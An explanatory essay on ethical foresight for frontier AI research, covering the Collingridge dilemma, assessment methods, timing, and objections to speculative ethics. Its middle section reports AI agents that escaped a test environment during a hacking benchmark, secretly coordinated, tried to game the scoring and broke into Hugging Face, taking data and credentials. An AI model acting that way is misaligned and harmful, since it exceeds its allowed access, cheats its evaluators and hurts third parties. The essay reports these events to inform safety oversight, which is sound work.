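# Ethical foresight for frontier AI research: anticipating distant benefits and harms while the research is under way

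## What ethical foresight is and why it has to happen during the research

Ethical foresight is structured work to anticipate the morally important effects of a technology while people can still influence them. It grew out of postwar government planning, and most of its current methods developed during debates over biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology. Frontier AI research, which aims to build AI systems more capable than any today, is a recent and awkward application because the assessment has to start before the system exists.

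In September 2022 the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, described how it had prepared the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In that account, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) asked how researchers at the frontiers of AI can predict benefits and harms far in the future, how they can include many different perspectives when they do so, and what it takes to work through hard questions while the research is still under way, early enough to prevent harm. The company consulted more than 30 outside experts about AlphaFold, but the account covers only that project and leaves the general questions open.

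A technology's effects are hard to predict because they depend on people other than its makers. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, give the example of the telephone, which people first thought would be used mainly to broadcast music. Moral standards also change. An app that diagnoses illness from health data may fail because the public sees it as an invasion of privacy, or it may succeed and change what the public counts as private. The relevant knowledge is also spread among many people. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that no single agent is in a position to hold all the knowledge that acting well would require. If so, hiring more conscientious researchers will not be enough, because people outside the laboratory hold many of the missing facts.

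Ethical foresight overlaps with several neighbouring activities. A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or range attached, and its accuracy can be checked later. Ethical foresight uses forecasts but also requires deciding which effects matter morally, which someone forecasting a product's sales need not do. Technology assessment evaluates the effects of an existing or emerging technology on an industry, the environment or society, and often recommends remedies. Ethical foresight borrows heavily from it and concentrates on moral issues that may not have arisen yet. A legal compliance review compares a product with existing rules. An ethical evaluation has no such code to start from, as Floridi and Strait point out, so the assessor must first spell out what the harms are and how they may change. Tests of a finished model measure its capabilities, not how people use it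 or what follows from that use. They provide valuable evidence, but only after researchers have made most of the choices about what to build.

### The Collingridge dilemma

DeepMind's question about keeping pace with the science runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Many effects appear only once the technology is built into products, spreads, and leads people to change their habits. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control is harder by then because firms and users have a stake in keeping things as they are.

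Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, mainly by making decisions that are easy to correct rather than by predicting better. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs, choosing designs in which people can find and repair mistakes quickly, and continuing the public debate after the decision. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with this advice. Collingridge was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, since errors in them are expensive to undo. The data centres behind frontier AI fit that description closely. A trained model fits it less well as long as its developer can retrain or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), copies circulate and the developer can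 no longer withdraw it.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but varies in severity. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety cases, assessing how good the knowledge and how strong the control was in each. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as pollutants from combustion, because they could understand the emissions without fully understanding the invention. They also did well with civil aviation and, Parson argues against much public opinion, with nuclear power. Nobody can fully analyse how such systems fail, but a limited number of competent operators can build redundant safeguards into them.

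The cases most like frontier AI research are those in which the research itself carried the risk. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some of the first recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, while experts considered whether modified organisms might escape and spread. The work resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Very little was known about the risks, but control over the research was strong because public agencies funded much of it and the researchers formed a small, closely connected network. Nothing terrible happened, but Parson is careful about calling this a success, because good management can be hard to distinguish from luck when so little is known.

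Parson's list of badly managed risks includes harms that arise from people's reactions to a technology, as with smartphones and adolescent behaviour, and technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. He puts artificial intelligence in the latter group. His analysis suggests that the best chance of controlling frontier AI comes at the research stage, while few organisations are doing the work, but that is also when people know least about its effects. Public funders' power to suspend research, one of the controls he identifies, is weaker here than it was in biology because private companies pay for most frontier AI research.

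### Assessment alongside the research

When early knowledge is poor, waiting to learn more works only if there is enough time between a discovery and its wide use, and in AI that interval can be very short. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes the time from breakthrough to commercial deployment as collapsing. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar compares two advances from the history of the internet. PageRank, the research behind Google's search engine, took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, an advance in predicting which links people would click could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months. A new AI model can reach existing software through an ordinary update.

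Lazar acknowledges Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that frontier research often takes a long time to become products people use. He replies that AI will spread slowly in some sectors and almost immediately in others. This is reason enough to begin foresight during the research, since waiting is safe only if the delay is long wherever serious harm could occur. Lazar's broader case rests on four conditions: progress is rapid, the gap between discovery and deployment could be small, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them beforehand. He thinks AI meets all four.

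Early assessment does not require complete prediction. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argue that complete prediction is impossible because the consequences emerge as technology and society keep changing each other. They compare this with hurricanes. Nobody can predict an individual storm far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. They recommend making small, informed decisions, watching what happens and adjusting.

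The incremental approach works only if monitoring is good and people can still correct their mistakes. After an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous method, there may be no useful adjustment to make. That is a reason to do the most careful assessment before such a step, and to divide the step into smaller ones where possible.

Ethical foresight has to be repeated because research produces knowledge in stages. A first result, a prototype and a small trial each remove some uncertainty but also close off some options. If researchers assess the ethics only at the start, they have the least evidence to work with, but if they wait until the end, they can change very little. Floridi and Strait conclude that one-off exercises tend to fail because circumstances change and the analysis becomes outdated. They also report that design teams usually need a working prototype before they can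 begin an ethical evaluation, and by then they have already built some value judgements into it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that government policy through 2030 cannot depend on one forecast of progress. It proposes repeated revision but does not test the proposal.

Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, find that research projects still take up ethical and social questions late or not at all, and that foresight is often a speculative add-on. They blame funding and evaluation rules more than ignorance. They cite genetically modified crops as a cautionary case. In several regions, public engagement began only after developers had settled the technology and the commercial strategy, and the debate hardened into a dispute about risk and trust. They suggest that earlier engagement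 might have gone better, though this can't be tested.

Some critics think ethicists should not try to anticipate the future. Lazar takes seriously their objections that speculation about powerful AI can make marketing claims more credible, distract from present harms, and treat a technology's properties as if they determined its social effects. Some observers of early language models, for instance, concluded too soon that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. In defence of foresight, Lazar cites the use of machine learning in decisions about people. Researchers warned early that careless use would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared. Lazar credits the warnings for this, which is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much harm they prevented, and the record would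 look much the same if the warnings had been exaggerated.

### The impact pathway

A useful way to organise ethical foresight is to trace an impact pathway, which runs from research result to capability, access, use, social response, and finally benefit or harm. Suppose the research result is a way to learn the features of a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. The capability would be a system that reads any text aloud in that voice. Access would differ greatly depending on whether the laboratory published the code, sold a service that checks the speaker's consent, or kept the system to itself. Patients who are losing their speech could use the system to go on sounding like themselves, while fraudsters could use it to impersonate someone in a call to their relatives. In response, banks might stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and families might agree on a password. The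 resulting benefits and harms depend on each of these earlier steps.

Every link in the chain is uncertain. The method may work in the laboratory and fail on a noisy telephone line. A competitor may release the code that the first laboratory withheld. Patients may dislike the result, fraudsters may find that older tricks are cheaper, and banks may react in a month or in five years. If an assessor has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of the five links, given that the earlier judgements were right, the chance of being right about the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

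That figure applies to one particular route to voice fraud. The probability of voice fraud in general is higher, because several routes lead to the same harm and their probabilities add up (counting overlapping routes once). An assessor can therefore have good reason to expect a kind of harm without being able to say how it will happen. The chain also shows where people could intervene. The laboratory controls the research and the first release, but banks and telephone companies control much of the response.

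### How the methods developed

The idea of studying social effects alongside the science is older than the methods for doing it. Guston and Sarewitz trace the first official calls for such work in the United States to 1937. In 1947, a government report by the economist John Steelman quoted a proposal that social scientists should work "hand in hand" with natural scientists, so that many problems would never arise. That did not happen, and the foresight methods that spread from the 1950s served government planning and business strategy instead. One of them, Delphi, questions experts anonymously over several rounds. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) applies a version of it to the future of European AI governance.

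Technology assessment followed in the 1960s, and legislatures took it up. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until it abolished the agency in 1995. The office's charter called for early indications of good and bad effects, but Guston and Sarewitz judge that assessment in this period mostly advised society on how to respond to what science had already produced. Working for legislatures also kept assessors away from the laboratories. Sclove writes in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the office never developed a way to bring in the informed views of ordinary people.

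Meanwhile, in the 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers had developed constructive technology assessment, which feeds findings back into design. Guston and Sarewitz took this further in 2002 with real-time technology assessment, using nanotechnology as their example. It has four parts, which run at the same time: studying comparable past innovations, mapping who is researching what, tracking public knowledge and attitudes, and assessing possible impacts together with scientists and lay people. One case was a preliminary idea for tiny engineered crystals that would float in polluted air and capture the pollutants. If surveys at that stage revealed that people worry about breathing in the crystals, the chemists could still change direction. The paper proposes a programme and a hypothesis to test but reports no results, and Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that lay people may find such early research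 too abstract to engage with.

The philosopher Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, addressed the uncertainty more directly by comparing two approaches. Ethicists can study only generic features that will appear in nearly any application, as radioactive waste does with nuclear energy, which is fairly safe but misses a great deal. Or they can forecast particular devices and uses, which reveals many more issues but risks analysing things that never happen. Brey prefers forecasting, to the extent that forecasts can be reliable. He also separates three levels of analysis: the technology (a body of techniques), the artefact (a product made with them) and the application (a particular use of that product). These levels correspond roughly to the first half of the impact pathway. Brey expects the specific issues at the artefact and application levels to matter more in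 some cases than the fundamental ones. Five years later Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, still described the field as being in many ways in its infancy.

By 2020 there were enough methods to compare. Floridi and Strait sorted the most commonly cited ones into six families.

| Family | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced predictions (Delphi, prediction markets) | One probability, or a short list of likely outcomes | Firms fear leaks, and participants may understand the technology differently |
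| Technology assessment | Advice to decision-makers, or outside views built into design | Slow, costly and hard to combine with secrecy |
| Ethical technology assessment | A continuing dialogue with developers, guided by a checklist of nine issues | Draws on too narrow a circle and gives little guidance on evidence |
| Techno-ethical scenarios | A long-range account of how technology and morality may change each other | Describes likely controversies without saying which ought to concern us |
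| ETICA, a method for European policy | Several possible futures, with ranked issues and policy advice | Does not check its sources one by one; advice stays general |
| Anticipatory technology ethics (Brey) | Issues at the levels of technology, artefact and application | Takes much time, and its checklists may be incomplete |

Floridi and Strait judged these families by their design and did not score their past predictions, so they do not rank them by accuracy. They say successful methods tend to be more reliable at predicting small, local moral changes than shifts in institutions or general principles, but they give no figures. At the time of their review, they knew of no recorded case of anyone using a prediction market to forecast a technology's ethical outcomes.

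Floridi and Strait's main criticism concerns how the methods work inside companies. With a few exceptions, the methods explain how to conduct an inquiry but give little guidance on who should conduct it, where in the firm those people should sit, or how to extend the work across a large organisation. Most also ignore who the developer is, although a dating app from Facebook, which holds so much other data, raises issues that the same app from a small firm would not. Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because firms gain from speed and secrecy while foresight needs time and openness. Floridi and Strait believe that no method can fully overcome this conflict. A Facebook grant paid for part of their research, though this conclusion is unfavourable to the industry.

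The methods also don't specify which moral standard to apply. A checklist that starts from conservative values may differ from one that starts from European or Christian values, and a company with users in many countries cannot assume that those users all rank privacy or autonomy alike. Floridi and Strait recommend using several ethical theories at once, and mention regional guidelines, such as those a European Commission expert group published in 2019, as another possible benchmark. The theories will often agree that a harm deserves attention, but where they conflict, Floridi and Strait leave the choice to the ethicist's reasoned preference.

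## Deciding what to assess, when and how far ahead

A foresight exercise must be scoped before it starts. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) say developers often overlook this planning step, which they break into five decisions: who takes part, which system to study, which outcomes to look for, which methods to use, and how to respond to the results. In their example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs considers offering a chatbot to veterans who are waiting for a mental health counsellor. Assessors who study only the app will look for bad advice, while those who study the whole counselling service may also notice that veterans could drop out of human counselling, or that the department could cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut appointments.

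A frontier AI laboratory runs too many experiments to study each one this thoroughly, so it also has to choose which projects get a full assessment, and when. Many companies have tied both choices to release, reviewing a model thoroughly shortly before launch. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, criticised this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It pointed out that testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main risk is to the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR recommended that companies forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and test for dangerous ones before wide internal use at the latest.

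### The Hugging Face incident

Eighteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The benchmark has 898 tasks, in each of which an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the agents got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for internal systems.

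METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that, through an oversight, had no solution. METR concluded from their written reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. The attack gained them nothing, because they already had a way to produce the hidden data and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it.

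The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates under study and could remove confidential details. The counts are therefore approximate, but the main facts don't depend on them, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself.

The most important fact for timing is which model was involved. In a 28 July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the more capable model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. A review scheduled for release would therefore never have covered the prototype. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names.

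OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared server. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The security team closed one route, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages. The agents were communicating again by 8 July and got into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A new assessment would have made sense in late May, and again before the evaluations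 restarted.

Waiting for release had another drawback, because OpenAI had built many of its safeguards for the products it sells and did not use them in this evaluation. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The company also estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since by August OpenAI knew what to look for.

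The incident also exposes a gap in METR's earlier advice. OpenAI was doing roughly what METR had recommended, testing a model for dangerous capabilities inside the company, and the test itself caused the damage. Someone has to assess the test before it begins, including what the model could reach if the barriers failed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

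OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it describes pausing training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and demanding stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. It did this partly because of the incident and partly because of early evidence about the hacking abilities of a coming model. Earlier checks also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much as running it.

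### When to assess, and which projects

A research team can usually name five moments in advance at which it has new evidence and an important choice to make.

| Moment | What the team has to go on | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The aim, the method and earlier work | The research question, or whether to start |
| First strong result | A new capability at small scale | The direction of the work, and who learns of the result |
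| Before a large training run | Forecasts from smaller runs | The size of the run, the training goals, the security of the weights |
| Before tests with real tools | Behaviour in a sealed environment | Tools, permissions, monitoring, and who may stop the test |
| Before publication or release | Measured capabilities and outside comments | What to publish, for whom, and with which safeguards |

METR notes that a large training run is harder to reverse than a release through a company's own service. The company can take a model off its service, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them, even if nobody ever uses the model.

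Five full assessments of every project would be excessive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, instead has signatories run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points. Signatories may define these points by elapsed time, computing power, stage of development, who has access, or what tools the model can use. They look more closely if the results or a serious incident warrant it, and they must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. This may leave a gap for research prototypes, which might get only the light checks unless one of those checks gives cause for concern.

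A laboratory can choose which projects to assess according to what the system could do and what it could reach, whatever the plans for release. A project would get a full assessment if it may give people a seriously harmful ability they now lack, if the system will act on real computers or real people, or if the next step is irreversible. A method that makes training 10 per cent cheaper would normally get a page of notes and a review date.

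This kind of screening will miss things. OpenAI believes that its agents began seeking unauthorised contact because it had trained models to work together on shared tasks, and few reviewers would have stopped a proposal for such training. So any result that surprises the team should prompt a new assessment, in addition to the scheduled ones, and the person who hears about it should have the authority to stop the work.

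### Technology, artefact and application

The team also has to decide whether to assess the technology as a whole, a particular artefact or one application of it, which are the three levels Brey distinguishes. Nuclear technology has led to reactors, bombs and smoke detectors, which raise very different questions. To understand the technology, Brey would ask engineers. For future artefacts and applications, he would also consult existing forecasts, historians and sociologists of technology, and marketing experts. He accepts science fiction as a source of ideas, as long as someone checks that the ideas are plausible.

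For an agent built on a language model, assessment at the technology level covers the techniques for training a model on text, rewarding it for completing tasks and connecting it to software so that it can act. Some issues arise with almost anything made this way. Training can reward shortcuts that satisfy the scoring but defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the fortieth step an agent takes in a task that a person described in one sentence.

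At the artefact level, assessors examine a particular agent with its memory, passwords and controls. They can ask whether it keeps a record that a person can check, whether it can spend money without approval, and how quickly its operator can stop it. At the application level, the same agent might plan someone's holiday or sort a city's applications for housing benefit. Brey looks separately at the application's purpose, its side effects on users, and the rights of people who are not users. These include the housing benefit applicants, who did not choose the agent and could be left unable to pay their rent if it makes a mistake.

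These levels fit software less well than they fit reactors. A user can put a general-purpose agent to a new use by typing a sentence, so assessors can learn little about its applications from its design. Developers may also forget that an internal test is an application. One such test in July 2026 affected non-users, including Hugging Face and its customers.

de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, connects the levels to timing, using a nine-point scale of technological maturity that NASA devised. During basic research (points 1 to 3) she thinks ethicists should mostly examine the promises people make about a technology, who makes them, and who would have to live with the effects. Artefacts and applications become better subjects as prototypes start to work. She allows an exception for possible catastrophes. A large quantum computer could defeat much of today's computer security,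 for instance, so its consequences deserve study while the machines are still at an early stage. Even then she wants some sign that the technology is feasible.

It makes more sense to rate each use of a frontier AI model separately on such a scale than to give the model a single rating. The same model can be mature as a chatbot and experimental as an agent, and connecting it to a few tools may be enough to turn the chatbot into an agent.

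### How far ahead to look

One of Lazar's four conditions for looking ahead at all is that people can influence the outcome, and he thinks AI meets it unusually well. Developers can build restrictions into an AI agent, whereas an ethicist can advise on whether to permit human cloning but can hardly adjust the process.

Lazar suggests looking as far ahead as what he calls the technological horizon, meaning the possible futures we can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. If assessors imagine purely hypothetical systems, they have few rules to limit their speculation and nothing to adjust. If they also let society change freely, they have to forecast social change as well as the technology. Lazar therefore keeps both the systems and society fairly close to what exists.

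Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features of a plausible future system would make particular harms or benefits more likely in the society where it is deployed, rather than what the overall effect of AI will be. For example, agents will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power over their users. An agent that can do many tasks for its user could strengthen whichever platform runs it. He treats this as a hazard that designers and regulators can reduce, and does not predict that platforms will control everyone's agents.

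Transformative AI is the harder case. Lazar uses the term for systems that rapidly change nearly every sector of society and have unprecedented capabilities that are difficult to foresee in detail. He suspects that even these systems are not too far off to consider now. He sees a real chance that they will arrive within a decade, probably with an architecture much like today's and from today's leading companies, in a world whose main institutions are still recognisable.

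He also suggests cautious ways to begin. Assessors can examine a company's plan on its own terms. A company that wants to build a safe superintelligence but has no account of how citizens would control it already poses a risk to democracy, even if the system does exactly what its makers intend. They can also look for assumptions that would stop being true. Moral and political theories generally assume that persons have roughly equal abilities, and none has had to cover persons who can copy themselves or merge.

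Lazar accepts that studying transformative AI in this way is feasible only if future systems resemble present ones and the world around them stays broadly the same. Events since he wrote in April 2025 support the first premise fairly well. The agents of July 2026 were still language models trained with rewards, and OpenAI explained their behaviour partly by reward hacking, which researchers had described a decade earlier in a program that played a boat-racing game. METR had listed unintended goals during training and internal use among the dangers, but its list did not include hundreds of agents dividing up the work and passing each other instructions, while a few refused to take part on ethical grounds. Knowing how a system works helped people anticipate the kind of hazard but was much less help in anticipating its form, which is a reason to prefer Lazar's modest question about hazards to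 a detailed prediction.

The premise about institutions has held up less well. Lazar claimed only that they were stable in broad outline, and the leading companies are largely the same. But the rules closest to the technology have changed much faster. Within six weeks of the break-in, OpenAI tightened the security of its research and announced changes to its safety framework. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code expected its strictest duties to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. But they warned that the AI Act's threshold for those duties, 10²⁵ computing operations in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

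Transformative AI poses a further difficulty. If it changes every sector, present institutions can help us anticipate the world in which it arrives, but not the world a few years later. Lazar concedes much of this, and says that anyone going further should explain step by step how the new arrangements would develop from the old ones.

A team needs dates even when its horizon isn't defined as a number of years. These depend partly on how long other people would need to respond. A software company may repair a flaw in days, while a hospital may keep vulnerable equipment for years. The dates also depend on how soon more capable systems will appear. Companies that follow the European Commission's code estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The team should also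 date its assumptions about laws and company rules, since those may become outdated before its technical assumptions do.

### Objections to speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known complaint in 2007, writing about nanotechnology. He argued that ethicists first say certain consequences will follow if a technology proves possible, then discuss how to respond as though the technology will arrive. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, gives the example of the claim that if nanotechnology's more extravagant promises are possible, we must prepare for global abundance and adjust our economies. Nobody has properly tested whether they are possible, but the call to prepare makes them seem inevitable. Nordmann also thought that ethicists were wasting limited attention on incredible futures.

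Rebecca Roache argued in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, a severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even when it is very unlikely. This is a good reason to consider speculative outcomes, but it doesn't stop people from later treating a possibility as a fact. To guard against that, a team can write down what each finding assumes, with the evidence for that assumption, and take more drastic measures only when the evidence is stronger. A mere possibility can justify recording everything an agent does, but abandoning the project would usually require more evidence.

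Lazar answers the related charge that ethicists help companies advertise. He thinks a claim about what would follow from a capability cannot plausibly add to hype. This seems hasty, because if Nordmann is right about how people treat conditionals, a careful paper on superintelligence can still end up in a sales pitch. The danger is smaller with a narrow claim about an agent that already works in the laboratory.

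Others worry that present harms will be neglected. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously and are open to forecasting, but they object to multiplying a small, subjective probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, which makes any present injustice seem negligible by comparison. They also suspect that this reasoning undervalues slow institutional dangers, such as rights violations that weaken democracy and leave society unable to cooperate in a crisis, though they acknowledge that they would need empirical research to show this.

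Lazar replies that attention is not fixed, and that whether one cause takes it from another is an empirical question. Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety, but this doesn't show that work on present harms lost funding as a result. Within a single lab the competition is more direct, since the same few people may have to do both kinds of work. Assessing only the next few years at least avoids the arithmetic that Müller and Spielkamp object to, because it doesn't count a vast future population. It can also include harms that are already happening. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify as a present or a distant harm, because the model was an unreleased prototype but the victims were real.

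A more radical objection is that prediction is a way of exercising power. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, argues that technology executives who announce an inevitable future are usually selling something. People who believe them buy the product or stop resisting it, which helps make the prediction come true. She would ask who is predicting, who gains if others believe the prediction, what evidence supports it and, above all, which future people want.

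Véliz's questions belong in any company's assessment of its own product. Answering them can't settle whether a forecast is correct, because people with a financial interest sometimes have the best information. OpenAI benefits from a reputation for building powerful models, for example, but outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. Véliz also says that the real issue is how dangerous the people and companies behind AI are. The incident partly supports this. No human directed the attack, but people had decided to run the tests without the monitoring they used elsewhere.

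Katzman and colleagues share her view that the future is open, and they judge anticipation by the action it leads to. If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast turns out wrong in a narrow sense, but the work has succeeded. By this standard, though, a team could easily take credit for preventing a harm that was never going to happen.

### An agent that repairs software

An invented case shows how these choices fit together. A company's research team is halfway through training an agent that finds and repairs flaws in software. The team decides on a full assessment because the same skill could help an attacker, and because the agent will soon need real tools. The assessment has the following scope.

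> The assessment covers an AI agent that reads source code, looks for flaws an attacker could exploit, and writes repairs. So far the agent has worked only on copies of open-source programs in a sealed environment. The team will ask what benefits and harms would follow if the agent became as good at finding flaws as the best human specialists, whether or not its repairs improved as quickly. The team will consider the people who maintain software, the people and organisations that depend on it, and anyone the agent could affect during testing. The period runs from today until two years after the first outsider gets access, since some users will take that long to install repairs. The team assumes that present arrangements for reporting flaws will continue, and will check this assumption every three months. The assessment leaves out the effects of AI on programmers' jobs in general. The team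 will report before the second half of training, before the agent gets real tools or a network connection, and before any publication or release. Work stops for a new assessment if the agent leaves its environment, makes unauthorised contact with another agent, or reaches the specialists' level earlier than expected. The head of security can order that stop without the project leader's consent.

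## Listing the possible benefits and harms

Once the scope is settled, the team lists the benefits and harms that might follow from the research. It should collect entries for a while before judging any of them, because people keep odd ideas to themselves when they expect criticism. People also forget ideas while waiting for a turn to speak. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, give both as reasons to replace free discussion with a structured method. In their workshops, participants produce ideas, then group them, and only then decide how to respond. Even at the start, an entry has to be specific. For a companion chatbot, Govers and colleagues consider "mental health" too vague to act on, whereas developers can do something about a chatbot that flatters users to keep them attached.

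### Why researchers' own lists are narrow

Researchers who list the effects of their own work tend to miss many of them. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failures of nerve, in which people don't believe that a new technology is possible, from failures of imagination, in which they have too simple a picture of the world that will contain it. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) apply this distinction to AI in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. They think AI researchers now suffer mainly from failures of imagination, since the field already expects AI to solve almost anything.

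In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began asking authors to describe the broader impact of their papers, and Boyarskaya and her colleagues read the statements in 35 of them. Some authors treated a benefit to companies or governments as a benefit to everyone, and looked for harm only in war or mass disaster. Others blamed any misuse on the engineers who would apply the method later, or thought that theoretical work was exempt. One team wrote that a failure of its method would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". In better statements, authors named several affected groups and admitted uncertainty. Boyarskaya and her colleagues used papers that happened to be online early and gave no counts for each pattern, so their study shows what kinds of blind spot exist but not how common they are.

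*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten Google employees who wrote prompts for language models. Three of the four with a background in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. In a later experiment, most participants began with ways the model could fail, such as producing a wrong summary. This approach misses harms from a system that works perfectly, such as students handing in its summaries as their own. That is a serious gap for frontier research, because many of the gravest concerns are about systems that do exactly what their users ask.

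Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that lack of imagination is an explanation, and incentives probably matter too. Some of the statements they read were close to sales pitches, and one Google engineer admitted using compliance checklists only when required. Better techniques won't help much if nobody wants a long list.

### Checklists and taxonomies

A checklist makes a team consider subjects it would not have raised. In 2006 the philosophers Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed nine areas for ethical technology assessment:

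- how information spreads and what people do with it
- who gains or loses power over others
- social contact
- privacy
- sustainability
- human reproduction
- justice between genders and towards minorities
- international relations
- changes in what people value

The team takes each area in turn and asks what could get better or worse. For the agent that repairs software, under "international relations" the team might consider a government using it to collect flaws for spying without disclosing them. Under "social contact", someone might notice that junior programmers learn by reviewing each other's repairs and would do less of this if the agent made the repairs. "Human reproduction" probably yields nothing and needs only a minute.

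In the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), each team completed one of three published assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job applicants. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms. But Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that checklists can also narrow people's thinking. Most are too general to reflect differences between technologies, and they carry their writers' unstated norms. For instance, none of Palm and Hansson's nine areas points directly to a system that acts against its operator's wishes.

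Taxonomies are more detailed because they sort risks that other people have already described. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published an early one for language models, with six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from interacting with a humanlike system, and the effects of automation on jobs, access and the environment. Language models mostly produced text at the time, so the taxonomy has little on agents that run commands on other people's computers.

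Teams can now use the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines the risks from many published frameworks. It classifies the risks by subject and by cause: whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. The causal questions are especially good prompts because a team can go through the combinations of answers and see where it has listed no risks. A company that thinks mostly about its customers may have no entry for harm that an AI system causes before deployment, which is what happened to Hugging Face.

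It is safer for a team to make its own list before consulting a taxonomy of risks, because a taxonomy contains only what somebody has already thought of. It also leaves out benefits, so a team that relies on it will list hardly any.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning looks for early signs of change outside the project, in research, politics and business. Participants typically nominate many issues, then score and discuss them until a short list remains. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, for example, drew on 33 contributors from several countries to identify 12 issues in the military use of AI to enhance human performance. These included soldiers' consent to working closely with AI and the possible hacking of devices connected to the brain.

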